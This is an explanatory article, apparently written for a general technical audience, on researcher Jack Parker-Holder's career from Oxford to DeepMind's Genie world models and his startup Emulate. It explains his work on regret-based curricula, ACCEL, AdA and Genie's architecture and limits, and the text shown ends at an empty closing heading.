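# Jack Parker-Holder: research career from Oxford to Google DeepMind's Genie models and Emulate

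## Who is Jack Parker-Holder, and what is the career so far?

Jack Parker-Holder is a British machine learning researcher and one of the three founders of Emulate, a UK startup that works on AI models of the physical world. He previously worked at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, where he started the Genie project, a series of models that generate game-like worlds a user can move around in. His earlier research, at Oxford and Facebook's AI laboratory, was on training AI systems with tasks that get harder as the systems improve. Many online biographies are out of date and still place him at DeepMind. Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* that Parker-Holder founded Emulate in August 2026 with Matthew McGill and Philip Ball, two colleagues from DeepMind's world-model team.

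In this work, an agent is an AI system that observes and acts in an environment, which may be a game, simulation or task. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent tries something, gets a numerical reward if the outcome is good, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. For example, a simulated robot might earn a point for every metre it walks without falling.

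A world model predicts how an environment will change, including how it will respond to an agent's actions. An agent can practise inside a good world model instead of in the real environment, which matters when the alternative is practising with an expensive robot. People use the term loosely, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today" (Fortune, 2026). Li explains that language models learn the statistical patterns of text, while world models learn the patterns of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface or how an object reacts to a push. For Parker-Holder's purposes, the response to actions matters most, because an agent can't practise in a model that generates video but doesn't take actions as input.

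A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. Television static doesn't qualify because nobody learns anything from it, even though it is always new. A fixed book of puzzles doesn't qualify either, because people can learn from it but the puzzles eventually run out.

### From finance to Oxford

Parker-Holder studied mathematics at the University of Exeter from 2009 to 2012 and then spent seven years at JPMorgan. Some biographies call him a former trader and others a former vice president in quantitative research. According to his guest profile from TWIML AI, a machine learning podcast, he did both jobs in New York, and he traded exchange-traded funds.

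He came to machine learning through a part-time master's degree at Columbia University between 2016 and 2018, while still working at the bank. The degree was in quantitative methods for the social sciences, but his research there was on evolutionary algorithms for reinforcement learning, according to a University of Oxford biography. An evolutionary algorithm makes many slightly altered copies of an agent, tests them, and builds the next version from those that scored well. The usual alternative, gradient descent, calculates how to change each of a neural network's internal numbers to improve the result. By 2019 he was publishing on related methods as a joint first author with Krzysztof Choromanski and Aldo Pacchiano.

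He still held this idea when he gave a podcast interview to the AI company Imbue after his doctorate. He conceded that gradient descent works very well on today's neural networks and that evolving those same networks might do worse. But he said there could be other networks that evolution can find and gradient descent cannot.

In 2019 he left JPMorgan for a doctorate at Oxford under Stephen Roberts, in the Machine Learning Research Group. His stated interest was generalisation, or getting agents to cope with conditions that differ from their training. One of his two approaches was to automate choices that researchers otherwise make by hand, such as the size of each learning step. In 2020 and 2021 he was first author of papers on training a population of agents at once and adjusting their settings while they train. His co-authors included Vu Nguyen and Roberts.

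The other direction was making the agent itself more robust, and the important collaborator here was Philip Ball, now a co-founder of Emulate. Ball, Parker-Holder and Roberts co-authored four conference papers in 2021 and 2022, three of them about agents that learn with the help of a world model. One of the 2021 papers used data recorded in a single environment to train an agent to handle changes in that environment's dynamics without further practice. These world models were small and covered simulated control tasks, so they were much simpler than a model that generates a playable world. Ball and Parker-Holder, two of Emulate's three founders, were working on world models together before the Genie project existed.

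Parker-Holder did two internships during his doctorate. The first, in 2020, was with the machine learning group at the investment manager Aspect Capital. The second, in 2021, was at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in London with Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette, and it influenced his later work more. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette, Minqi Jiang and Michael Dennis became his co-authors on unsupervised environment design, the automatic generation or selection of training environments to suit an agent's current ability. Jiang and Dennis were joint first authors of the group's 2021 paper on the subject. Parker-Holder and Jiang were joint first authors of the 2022 paper that introduced ACCEL, which produces new tasks by editing earlier ones.

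His years at the bank influenced how he explains this research. He told Imbue that an investor cannot expect to make money in every situation, but can try to make sure that no conceivable scenario is ruinous. He wanted to apply the same principle to agents by sampling scenarios from a generative world model and checking that the agent does not fail catastrophically in any of them. The comparison is informal, but it connects the two halves of his career, since the world model supplies the scenarios and the curriculum (the order in which an agent meets its training tasks) exposes the agent to the hard ones.

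### Google DeepMind

Parker-Holder most likely joined DeepMind in 2022. Imbue introduced him as a recent arrival there when it interviewed him, and the interview's reading list includes PaLM and Chinchilla, two language models released in spring 2022. According to SXSW London's speaker profile of him, he also started the Genie project that year.

At DeepMind, he joined people he already knew. Rocktäschel's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as leader of FAIR London's reinforcement learning team until April 2022 and of DeepMind's Open-Endedness Team from May. Parker-Holder became a research scientist on that team. Grefenstette also moved to DeepMind, as a director of research.

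His outlook at the time already matched his later work. In the Imbue interview, he described starting an agent on a simple problem and widening the range of problems over time, potentially to all possible ones. He thought this process could lead to something more general than existing AI. He was less interested in whether to call the result artificial general intelligence (AGI), because he saw generality as a matter of degree.

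One early DeepMind project took up this programme on a large scale. Parker-Holder co-wrote a 2023 paper with Rocktäschel, Edward Hughes and 24 others on an agent that adapts to unfamiliar tasks about as fast as people do. He, Dennis and Rocktäschel also co-wrote the 2024 position paper on open-endedness and superhuman AI, with Hughes as first author.

Parker-Holder rose through his work on Genie. According to TWIML AI, the motive was to train world models on data from across the internet, so that they could supply unlimited training environments for agents with real or simulated bodies. This directly addresses a practical limit on his doctoral research, because a method that picks ever harder tasks for an agent can only choose tasks that its simulator can build.

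The first Genie paper won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Parker-Holder and Shlomi Fruchter co-led Genie 3, which DeepMind presented in August 2025. He was leading DeepMind's World Models team by the time of the SXSW London profile, which is undated but mentions Genie 3. A profile from mid-2026 gives his title as research director, about four years after he started as a research scientist. Large teams built all of these models, so "started" and "co-led" do not mean sole authorship.

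### The post at University College London

While working at DeepMind, Parker-Holder was also an honorary lecturer at University College London (UCL), a title British universities give to people whose main job is elsewhere. He belonged to UCL's Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge (DARK) Lab, a reinforcement learning group. The lab says it studies complex, open-ended environments that keep presenting new observations but offer no reliable reward, so agents often have to create their own curricula.

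The lab's Bluesky profile, as reproduced on Flashes, lists Rocktäschel, Grefenstette, Parker-Holder and Roberta Raileanu as its leaders. Parker-Holder and Gabriel Brostow have also co-advised a UCL doctoral student whose research includes models that generate new environments.

The mid-2026 profile describes the university role differently, as adjunct faculty at BOLD Lab. BOLD (British Open-ended Learning and Discovery) is a much larger body that includes DARK. According to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*, it connects five existing research groups (FLAIR, WhiRL, DARK, AIRL and LASP) from Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London. Ntumba, in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, gives the government funding as £30 million. This is half of a £60 million public investment in two AI laboratories over six years.

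Parker-Holder has long-standing ties to the people in charge. The founding director, Jakob Foerster of Oxford, has been a co-author since 2020 and worked on ACCEL. Rocktäschel is also on the leadership team and has also left DeepMind. London Tech Week's speaker profile from June 2026, *Tim Rocktaschel*, describes the DeepMind job in the past tense. Parker-Holder is not among the five leaders Oxford lists for the launch, which is consistent with an adjunct post. It is unclear whether he has kept that post since founding Emulate.

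### Emulate

The exact date Parker-Holder left DeepMind is also unclear. He most likely left in the summer of 2026, between the profile that lists him as a research director and Emulate's founding in August.

On 5 August, Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind in 2010, was stepping down as its head to become chairman, after several months in which prominent executives had left. It added that other well-known staff were leaving to launch a startup. Based on the timing, that startup could be Emulate, but it could also be another company, and the timing does not show why Parker-Holder left.

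News of Emulate came out through its fundraising. On 17 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was in advanced talks to raise up to $700 million in a seed round. A seed round is normally a startup's first substantial investment and a tiny fraction of that size. Dina compared the coverage and noted that both the Financial Times and Bloomberg reported that Index Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners would lead the round and Creandum would take part.

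According to Dina, the Financial Times reported a pre-money valuation (the company's value before the new investment) of $3.7 billion, while Bloomberg reported that Emulate was seeking a valuation of $3 billion. The $700 million difference is exactly the size of the round, so both figures may describe the same deal, with the higher one including the new money. Vazquez (2026), in *Exinvestigadores de Google DeepMind crean una startup*, writes that the round would bring Emulate's valuation to about $3.7 billion, which fits that reading. On that reading, investors would get about 19% of the company for a full $700 million. They would get about 16% if $3.7 billion is the value before the investment.

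The Financial Times warned that the parties had not agreed terms, and on 25 September Vazquez still described the negotiations as open. These reports do not show that Emulate has raised $700 million.

Even less is public about what Emulate will make. The company has operated in stealth and gave Bloomberg no comment. TMTPost's *DeepMind前研究人员创办的AI初创公司据报拟融资7亿美元*, a brief item from a Chinese business and technology outlet, describes its main work as AI systems that simulate and predict how the physical world operates. That is roughly the definition of a world model, and it leaves open whether the customers will be robotics companies, game studios, or other laboratories that need training environments.

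Investors would be paying for the founders and their record. Other investors have made the same bet in 2026. David Silver, another former DeepMind scientist, raised $1.1 billion in April for Ineffable Intelligence, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Dina also points to AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's world-model company, which raised $1.03 billion in March. Vazquez counts Emulate as the third British startup this year with DeepMind alumni behind it and the prospect of raising hundreds of millions of dollars, after Ineffable and Recursive Superintelligence. These sums show strong demand for such teams, but they are very little evidence of whether Emulate's technology works.

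Emulate will also have to compete with its founders' old project. DeepMind announced the release of Genie 4 on 27 October (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), about two months after Parker-Holder, McGill and Ball founded the company.

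## How did the early research train agents on tasks that adapt to them?

Agents trained by reinforcement learning are often brittle. An agent that has mastered one racetrack may fail on another that differs only slightly. The usual remedy, domain randomisation, varies the training environment at random, but in a complex environment most random variations are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Parker-Holder's doctoral research looked for ways to pick useful variations automatically as the agent improves.

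In his Oxford thesis, *Towards Truly Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning*, Parker-Holder (2022) argued that the main obstacle to more general agents is the reliance on fixed, hand-designed set-ups. An agent that trains on a simple problem soon masters it and stops improving, while an agent dropped into a very complex environment struggles to learn at all. He proposed starting simple and letting both the tasks and the agent's own settings change automatically. He used Go as an example. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than AlphaGo by learning without human games, and its successor MuZero also learned the rules. But MuZero would have nothing left to learn once it had found every strategy in Go, so to keep improving, a system also has to find its own problems.

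### Population-Based Bandits

The first part of this programme dealt with the agent's settings, or hyperparameters, whose best values can change during training. An earlier method, population-based training, trains several agents in parallel. It periodically replaces the weakest agents with copies of the strongest and randomly changes the copies' settings, often by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2. This works well with many agents, but a small population can easily miss good settings.

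*Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts, 2020) kept the copying but replaced the random changes with a statistical model. The model predicts how much each combination of settings will improve an agent and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It gives older results less weight, because settings that helped early on may not help later. The algorithm then adds a bonus for uncertainty to each predicted improvement and picks the combination with the highest total, which leads it to try little-tested settings.

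With four agents, the method beat population-based training by 24%, 48% and 57% on three simulated control tasks but did 8% worse on a fourth, balancing a double pendulum. With eight agents, the gains were only 5% and 11% on the two tasks tested. With 16, both methods reached top scores on a walking task, though the new method did so more efficiently. The method therefore mainly helped researchers who could not run a large population of agents.

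The paper also proved that the average shortfall from the best settings shrinks towards zero over time, if the effect of the settings changes slowly enough. This was the first such guarantee for this family of methods. Parker-Holder says he conceived the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and credits Vu Nguyen with all the theory.

### Regret, and why it is hard to measure

The second part dealt with the tasks. Unsupervised environment design, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, treats training as a game between a student (the agent) and a teacher (a program that picks levels). A level is one concrete version of an environment, such as a particular maze. If the teacher simply looks for levels where the student earns little, it will end up picking impossible ones. Dennis and colleagues therefore had the teacher look for high regret:

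regret(π, θ) = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the student's current way of acting (its policy), and π* is the best possible policy for that level. V is the expected total reward from following a policy, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

For example, take four mazes in which reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns 0. These numbers are invented.

| Maze | Best possible reward | Student's average reward | Regret |
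|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, open corridor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: one misleading turn | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D: long, winding route | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Regret is zero in maze A because the student already does as well as possible, and in maze B because no agent could do better there. A teacher that maximises regret therefore picks from C and D, where the student can still improve.

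With this choice, the student's worst-case regret is as low as possible if the teacher and student reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. If the rewards are also suitable, the student can solve every solvable level. But training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

A more practical problem is that the "best possible reward" column is usually unknown. Filling it in would require a perfect agent for every level, which would make training another unnecessary. The teacher cannot tell maze B from maze D using only the student's scores.

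Researchers therefore estimate regret, and the papers Parker-Holder worked on used two main estimates. Both use the agent's running prediction of how much reward it will collect. The first, positive value loss, averages how far results beat the prediction over an attempt, counting any shortfall as zero. The second, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the prediction at each step from the highest reward the agent has earned on the level, then averages the differences. Neither works well in maze D. The agent has never earned any reward there and has probably learned to expect none, so both estimates are near zero although the true regret is 1.

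### Replay-guided design

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) brought together two existing ways of choosing levels. PAIRED, from the 2020 paper, trains a teacher to build levels and estimates regret as the difference in reward between two students. Prioritized Level Replay generates levels at random, without training a teacher, then stores the ones that seem most useful and returns to them later.

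The paper showed that the replay method could have the same kind of equilibrium guarantee as PAIRED if the agent learned only from the levels it replays and tried new random levels only to score them. This change looks odd because it gives the agent less data to learn from.

To test the change, the team trained agents on random racetracks and then ran them on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. The modified method did significantly better overall than the original, even though it learned from only half of the driving it collected. Filtering random levels also worked better than training a teacher to build them, as PAIRED does. In mazes, both versions of replay clearly beat PAIRED well before they reached 250 million training steps, even when PAIRED had 3 billion.

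Jiang and colleagues warned that these methods cannot be expected to produce robust agents if the simulator's adjustable parameters do not match the situations the agent will face. If a driving simulator has no setting for ice, no curriculum will include an icy road. This is the approach's main weakness, and better estimates of regret cannot fix it.

### ACCEL

Random generation also cannot build on the good levels it has already found. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, addressed this with ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. The loop works as follows:

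1. Start with simple levels, such as empty rooms.
2. Pick a stored level with high estimated regret and train the agent on it.
3. Make a few small random edits, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal.
4. Let the agent attempt the edited level without learning from the attempt, and estimate its regret there.
5. Store the edited level if its estimated regret is high enough, then return to step 2.

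The loop also occasionally tests a newly generated level. As the agent masters the stored levels, their regret falls and harder edited levels replace them.

The loop relies on small edits causing small changes in regret. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025), a later application of environment design, makes the same assumption, but it does not always hold. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a key and a locked door. Usually the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. But if a small edit makes the door block the only route, the agent must find the key first, and the maze becomes much harder.

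The maze experiments compared ACCEL with domain randomisation, PAIRED, the modified replay method and a teacher that minimised the student's reward. On mazes designed by people, which the agents had not seen in training, ACCEL's combined success rate was close to 100%, while the next best method, replay, stayed below 80%. On mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than the training mazes, ACCEL solved 53% and replay 25%, and the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, which is a general strategy but only works in mazes whose walls are all connected.

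The other main test used a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground. In the full version, with eight adjustable terrain parameters, ACCEL reached nearly 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times the score of replay. A second experiment used five parameters and ten training runs per method. It also included ALP-GMM, an earlier curriculum method. The share of test attempts each method solved was:

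| Terrain | Replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (never seen in training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Mixed obstacles | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extremely hard mixtures | 1% | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL had the best score in every row, although its lead over ALP-GMM on pits was within the margin of error. It still failed about seven times in eight on stairs and on the hardest terrain. When the team removed parts of the method, they found that editing helped and that starting with simple levels mattered even more for the walking robot. Relying on simple starting levels is a limitation because some environments have no obvious simple version.

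The paper also compared ACCEL with POET, an evolutionary method that trains many specialist agents, each paired with its own terrain. ACCEL trained one generalist on a single graphics processor and produced terrain of comparable difficulty. It used far fewer training steps than POET, though the paper gives the share as under 0.05% in one place and under 0.5% in another. The two methods had different goals, however, and ACCEL's agents rarely succeeded on six terrains that POET's specialists had solved.

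### Have regret estimates held up?

Results since then have been mixed, and some of the strongest criticism has come from people close to the original work. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the two usual estimates of regret in a simulated robot-navigation task and found that they tracked how often the agent succeeded instead. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. In a version with several robots, the leading environment-design methods did no better than random levels. Jakob Foerster, who co-wrote the ACCEL paper, and Nick Hawes, who examined Parker-Holder's thesis, both worked on *No Regrets*.

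Rutherford and colleagues' results supported the theory more than the estimates. True regret worked well as a guide to training where they could calculate it. For other cases, they proposed a score called learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. In the invented example, maze C scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the other three score zero. Training on high-learnability levels beat both replay and ACCEL in four test domains, including the standard mazes. The team also used a tougher test than earlier papers had, sampling 10,000 solvable levels and measuring each agent on the ones where it did worst.

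Learnability has drawbacks too. Measuring the success rate takes extra attempts, and the method suits tasks with a clear success or failure. It also gives maze D a score of zero, so a solvable level goes unused until the agent happens to solve it.

Since then, some researchers have replaced the estimates of regret, while others have tried to improve them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to choose levels. *TRACED* (2025) keeps regret as the goal and proposes a better estimate, as do Mead and colleagues. Their score compares what the agent earned with the best outcome possible according to its own predictions. They also built a generator that creates each level piece by piece as the agent explores it. Together, the score and generator consistently beat existing methods, and the advantage grew in larger environments, where replaying random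 levels failed. But an impossible level can score like a hard one, so the method gives zero to any level the agent has never solved, and it still doesn't handle Maze D correctly.

ACCEL is therefore no longer the best-performing method in these tests. Its idea of training agents on tasks at the limit of their ability has held up better than its method of finding those tasks.

### AdA

At DeepMind, Parker-Holder worked on a much larger test of automatic curricula, using an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent). DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, led by Feryal Behbahani and Edward Hughes, described AdA in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The paper lists Parker-Holder as one of 13 core contributors, for "curriculum research, paper writing".

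AdA trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. In one task, the agent has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. Hidden rules determine what happens when objects meet. One combination creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. The agent has to experiment to find out which is which.

The training method is called meta-reinforcement learning, or learning how to learn. The agent gets several attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, so it can use what it discovered earlier. After training, its neural network stays fixed and the agent adapts to new tasks through memory alone.

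The curriculum drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks and used a version of the modified replay method. It scored each task by the errors in the agent's reward predictions, a rough stand-in for regret. It counted only errors from the last attempt, because earlier errors may just mean that the agent is exploring. This curriculum clearly beat picking tasks at random. It also beat a simpler filter for removing tasks that looked too easy or too hard, especially when the agent had many attempts.

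To compare AdA with people, the team recruited 100 players and gave them 30 new tasks designed by hand. Both AdA and the players improved with more attempts, and AdA generally improved at least as quickly. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The result also covers only how quickly AdA adapts after its 100 billion training steps, whereas the players had 23 practice tasks in XLand.

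That training took five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised AI chips. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) points out that most academic laboratories cannot train at this scale, and offers a much faster grid-based alternative.

AdA's failures also show how much the simulator matters. People could solve a task that required using one object to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had almost no chance to learn the skill. In early tests, human demonstrations helped with some tasks but could not make up for gaps in the training tasks. Parker-Holder had already proposed in his thesis that agents could be trained inside world models learned from data instead of hand-built simulators.

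## How do the Genie world models work, and what have they achieved?

Genie began as a response to the same shortage of rich simulators that limited AdA. In *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, an interview for the venture capital firm a16z's speedrun newsletter, Parker-Holder said his team had the "crazy idea" in 2022 of training a world model to generate environments. Language models and image generators were improving quickly, and the team expected video to follow, and then interactive video.

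Internet video was plentiful, but recordings of gameplay don't show which buttons the player pressed. Earlier world models typically learned from recorded actions, and labelling the videos by hand would have cost too much. The first Genie's main contribution was a way to learn without action labels.

### The first Genie

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis et al., 2024) describes a model that combines three neural networks to turn a single image into a simple playable game.

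The first is a video tokenizer, which compresses each frame into a grid of tokens, each drawn from a fixed set of 1,024 codes. Predicting these tokens is much easier than predicting every pixel.

The second network, the latent action model, infers what the player might have done. During training, one half of it takes the frames so far and the next frame, and assigns one of eight codes to the change. The other half receives only the earlier frames and the code, and reconstructs the next frame. Eight codes are too few to describe a whole picture, so a code is most useful if it captures the main change that the earlier frames don't predict, such as whether the character jumped or ran left. These codes, called latent actions, are learned without labels, but each one keeps roughly the same meaning from one scene to another. In platform games, they included moving left, moving right, jumping and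 doing nothing.

The third network, the dynamics model, predicts the next frame's tokens from the earlier tokens and the latent action. In training, it receives the earlier frames with at least half of their tokens hidden.

To play, a person no longer needs the latent action model, apart from its list of eight codes:

1. The player supplies an image, and the tokenizer converts it into tokens.
2. The player presses one of eight buttons, each of which stands for a latent action.
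3. The dynamics model fills in the tokens of the next frame over 25 rounds.
4. The tokenizer turns those tokens back into a picture, and the loop returns to step 2.

The player has to find out what each button does by trying it, as with an unfamiliar games controller.

Bruce and colleagues collected about 244,000 hours of video of 2D platform games, much of it spoiled by menus or streamers' faces. They rated 10,000 videos by hand, which took about ten hours, and trained a small classifier to filter the rest, leaving 30,000 hours. In a test with a smaller model, training on the filtered set produced better video than training on the full set. The final Genie has 10.7 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), 10.1 billion of them in the dynamics model.

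The team also needed a way to measure whether the buttons did anything. It used this score:

controllability = PSNR(x, x̂) − PSNR(x, x̂′)

PSNR measures how closely one image matches another, and x is a real frame from a video. The model generates x̂ using the latent actions it inferred from that video, and x̂′ using random ones. If the actions have no effect, both match the real frame equally well and the score is zero. The latent action model takes raw pixels as input because that version scored 1.91 on platform games, while a version that took tokens scored 1.33, probably because compression had removed some information about movement.

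The method also worked outside games. The team trained a separate 2.5-billion-parameter model on videos of robot arms without using the recorded controls, and the model learned consistent actions such as up, down and left.

The first Genie was barely usable as a game. It produced about one frame per second and could take only 16 frames into account, or 1.6 seconds of play at the ten frames per second of its training videos. Anything off screen for longer could look different when it came back. The paper describing it still won a best paper award in 2024.

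Parker-Holder was one of six equal contributors. The paper credits the concept to him, Ashley Edwards and Tim Rocktäschel, and project leadership to those three and Jake Bruce. Edwards had already published work on latent actions in 2019. Bruce and colleagues advanced the idea by making it work on a huge collection of internet video.

### A first test with agents

The paper included one test of whether latent actions help to train an agent, using CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. Genie had almost certainly never seen the game. The team took videos of an expert playing it and used Genie's latent action model to label each step with one of the eight codes. They then trained an agent to predict the code for the expert's next action.

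The agent still had to learn which real button matched each code, so the team gave it a small set of expert examples with the true controls. With as few as 200 of these, it solved as many levels as an agent trained entirely on the expert's true actions.

This is good evidence that the latent actions are meaningful. But the agent learned by copying an expert in recordings of the real game, and it never practised inside a world Genie had generated. The result supports a more efficient way to learn from video, rather than the unlimited training environments Parker-Holder had set out to build.

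### Genie 2 and Genie 3

Later versions became much better to look at and play, while DeepMind disclosed less about how they worked.

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved from flat platform games to 3D worlds. The model still generates one frame at a time from past frames and the latest action, but it is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually removes it until a picture remains. It works on compressed frames to save computation. Players use an ordinary keyboard and mouse instead of eight unlabelled buttons. The team did not explain how the model learned to connect key presses with video, so it is unclear whether training still used latent actions.

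Genie 2 could show smoke, reflections and water, and often redraw things correctly when they came back into view. The full model was too slow to play in real time, and a faster version produced worse images. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that Genie 2's worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds.

To speed up generation, his team worked with Shlomi Fruchter, who had co-led DeepMind's video generator, Veo 2, and worked on GameNGen, which generated the game Doom in real time. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presents the resulting model. A user types a description of a world and can then walk through it at 24 frames per second. Its resolution is 720p, up from Genie 2's 360p, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*.

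| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2024 | December 2024 | August 2025 |
| Starting point | Image | Image | Text |
| Speed | About 1 frame per second | Real time only at reduced quality | 24 frames per second |
| Consistency | 16 frames of memory | Usually 10–20 seconds, at most a minute | A few minutes, with up to a minute of visual memory |
| Parker-Holder's role | One of four project leaders | Leader | Co-leader with Fruchter |

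Keeping the world consistent is hard because Genie 3 has no stored 3D map of it. Some other methods build such a map, which makes the scene stable but less lively. Genie 3 has only the description, the user's actions and the frames it has already generated. If a user returns to a temple after 40 seconds, the model has to find the relevant earlier frames and draw the same trees again, while responding to new input several times a second. Small errors can also build up, because each new frame depends on earlier ones.

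Genie 3 also lets users change the world by typing while they explore it, for example to make it rain or add a character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call these changes "promptable world events". They could be useful for training, because a researcher could put a rare hazard in front of an agent on demand. This resembles the editing step in ACCEL, except that the edit is a typed sentence rather than a change to a maze wall.

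Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed several limits. An agent can do little in these worlds besides move around, since most of the richer changes come from typed prompts. The model struggles to simulate interactions between several independent agents, cannot reproduce real places exactly, and often garbles written text. A session also lasts minutes, while many useful tasks take hours.

### Do agents get better in generated worlds?

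DeepMind has tested its SIMA agent in worlds generated by Genie 2 and Genie 3. SIMA follows written instructions in 3D games, using a keyboard and mouse as a person would. In one Genie 2 world, it stood between two houses and opened the red door or the blue door as instructed. In another, it was told to go where the plants were and chose the right archway in a cave. For Genie 3, the team gave SIMA a set of goals in each generated world. Genie 3 received only SIMA's movements, not its goals, so it could not simply produce a video of the agent succeeding.

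DeepMind had already trained SIMA elsewhere before these demonstrations. In them, SIMA was able to act in a generated world, and the world stayed stable long enough for a short task. Neither announcement included success rates or compared SIMA before and after practising in Genie, so they are not evidence that the practice made it more capable.

To measure any gain from training agents in generated worlds, researchers have to test those agents in the real environment and compare them with agents trained in other ways. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) did this on a small scale. Parker-Holder was the last of its seven authors and gave his University College London affiliation. The study used a much smaller diffusion model rather than Genie. Training that model and the networks that predict rewards and the end of a game took about ten hours on one consumer graphics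 card.

The team used seven simple video games from Procgen, a benchmark that includes CoinRun. For each game, it recorded a million steps of play on 200 levels by a mix of expert, mediocre and random players. It trained a world model on the recordings and then trained an agent entirely inside that model. It tested the agent on levels of the real game that were not in the recordings.

The curriculum set the starting point and length of each practice run. Half the time, it picked a random frame from the recordings and a random length of 5 to 22 steps. Otherwise, it returned to a stored starting point where the agent had recently done better than its own prediction. It chose these points using positive value loss, a measure from Parker-Holder's earlier work on mazes and racetracks, here applied to a learned world.

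The scores below are average rewards on the new levels over three training runs. The first column gives the best of six methods that learn directly from the recordings, without a world model.

| Game | Best without a world model | World model, random practice | World model, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
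| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

The curriculum version scored highest in every game, beating the best method without a world model by between 17% and about 47%. (Güzel and colleagues report a 35% gain on Maze, but their scores give 25%.) Random practice in the world model (middle column) was never more than 7% better or worse than learning directly from the recordings. Generated experience helped substantially only when the curriculum chose which parts to practise. This is the strongest link between the two halves of Parker-Holder's research, because it suggests that an unlimited supply of worlds is of little use without a good way to choose among them.

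The study's results are still far from what Genie is meant to achieve. Each world model covered one game and learned from recordings that included the player's actions and rewards, and the agents then faced new levels of the same game. A model like Genie would have to prepare agents for places and tasks that no one had recorded for that purpose, and someone would have to supply the rewards because the generated worlds don't include them. Güzel and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown large, general world models to be useful for training generalist agents.

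### Does a convincing world obey physics?

DeepMind has described Genie's abilities in strong terms. The abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Keynote #9 Genie 3* says the model has a rich understanding of the world. But a video model learns to produce pictures that resemble its training videos, and a picture can look right even when the physics is wrong. For example, the amount of water in a generated river might change from one moment to the next without any viewer noticing.

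The case that world models understand the world rests on the claim that prediction requires understanding. According to Google's *Ask a Techspert* interview with Parker-Holder and Fruchter, a model learns a representation of the world by simulating it moment by moment in reaction to an agent. For example, a model can better predict where a ball will be if it has learned something about how balls move.

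The evidence so far fits both views. When Bruce and colleagues gave the first Genie a flat landscape picture, the foreground moved faster than the distant background, as it would for a real traveller. This could reflect a grasp of depth, or the model may have learned a drawing convention, since platform games commonly use this effect. The trees that reappear correctly in Genie 3 are better evidence that it can keep track of a scene, although it could be copying details from earlier frames.

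Measurements would help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could drop objects in a generated world and compare their acceleration with real gravity, or check whether a car's stopping distance grows correctly with its speed. The Genie 2 and Genie 3 announcements relied on example clips and included no such tests.

DeepMind's researchers have been open about some of the models' failures. Bruce and colleagues warned that the first Genie could generate unrealistic futures. The Genie 2 team published outtakes, including one in which a ghost appeared in a garden while the player did nothing. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that movement in Genie 3 tends to fade in busier scenes. A viewer might not mind, but a robot practising catching a ball in such a scene could learn the wrong timing.

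An agent can still learn from an imperfect simulator, however. The Procgen agents trained in a rough, low-resolution copy of each game and still improved at the real one. A model's errors matter only if they affect the skill being learned, and researchers can only find that out by testing the agent outside the model.

### Project Genie, Waymo and Genie 4

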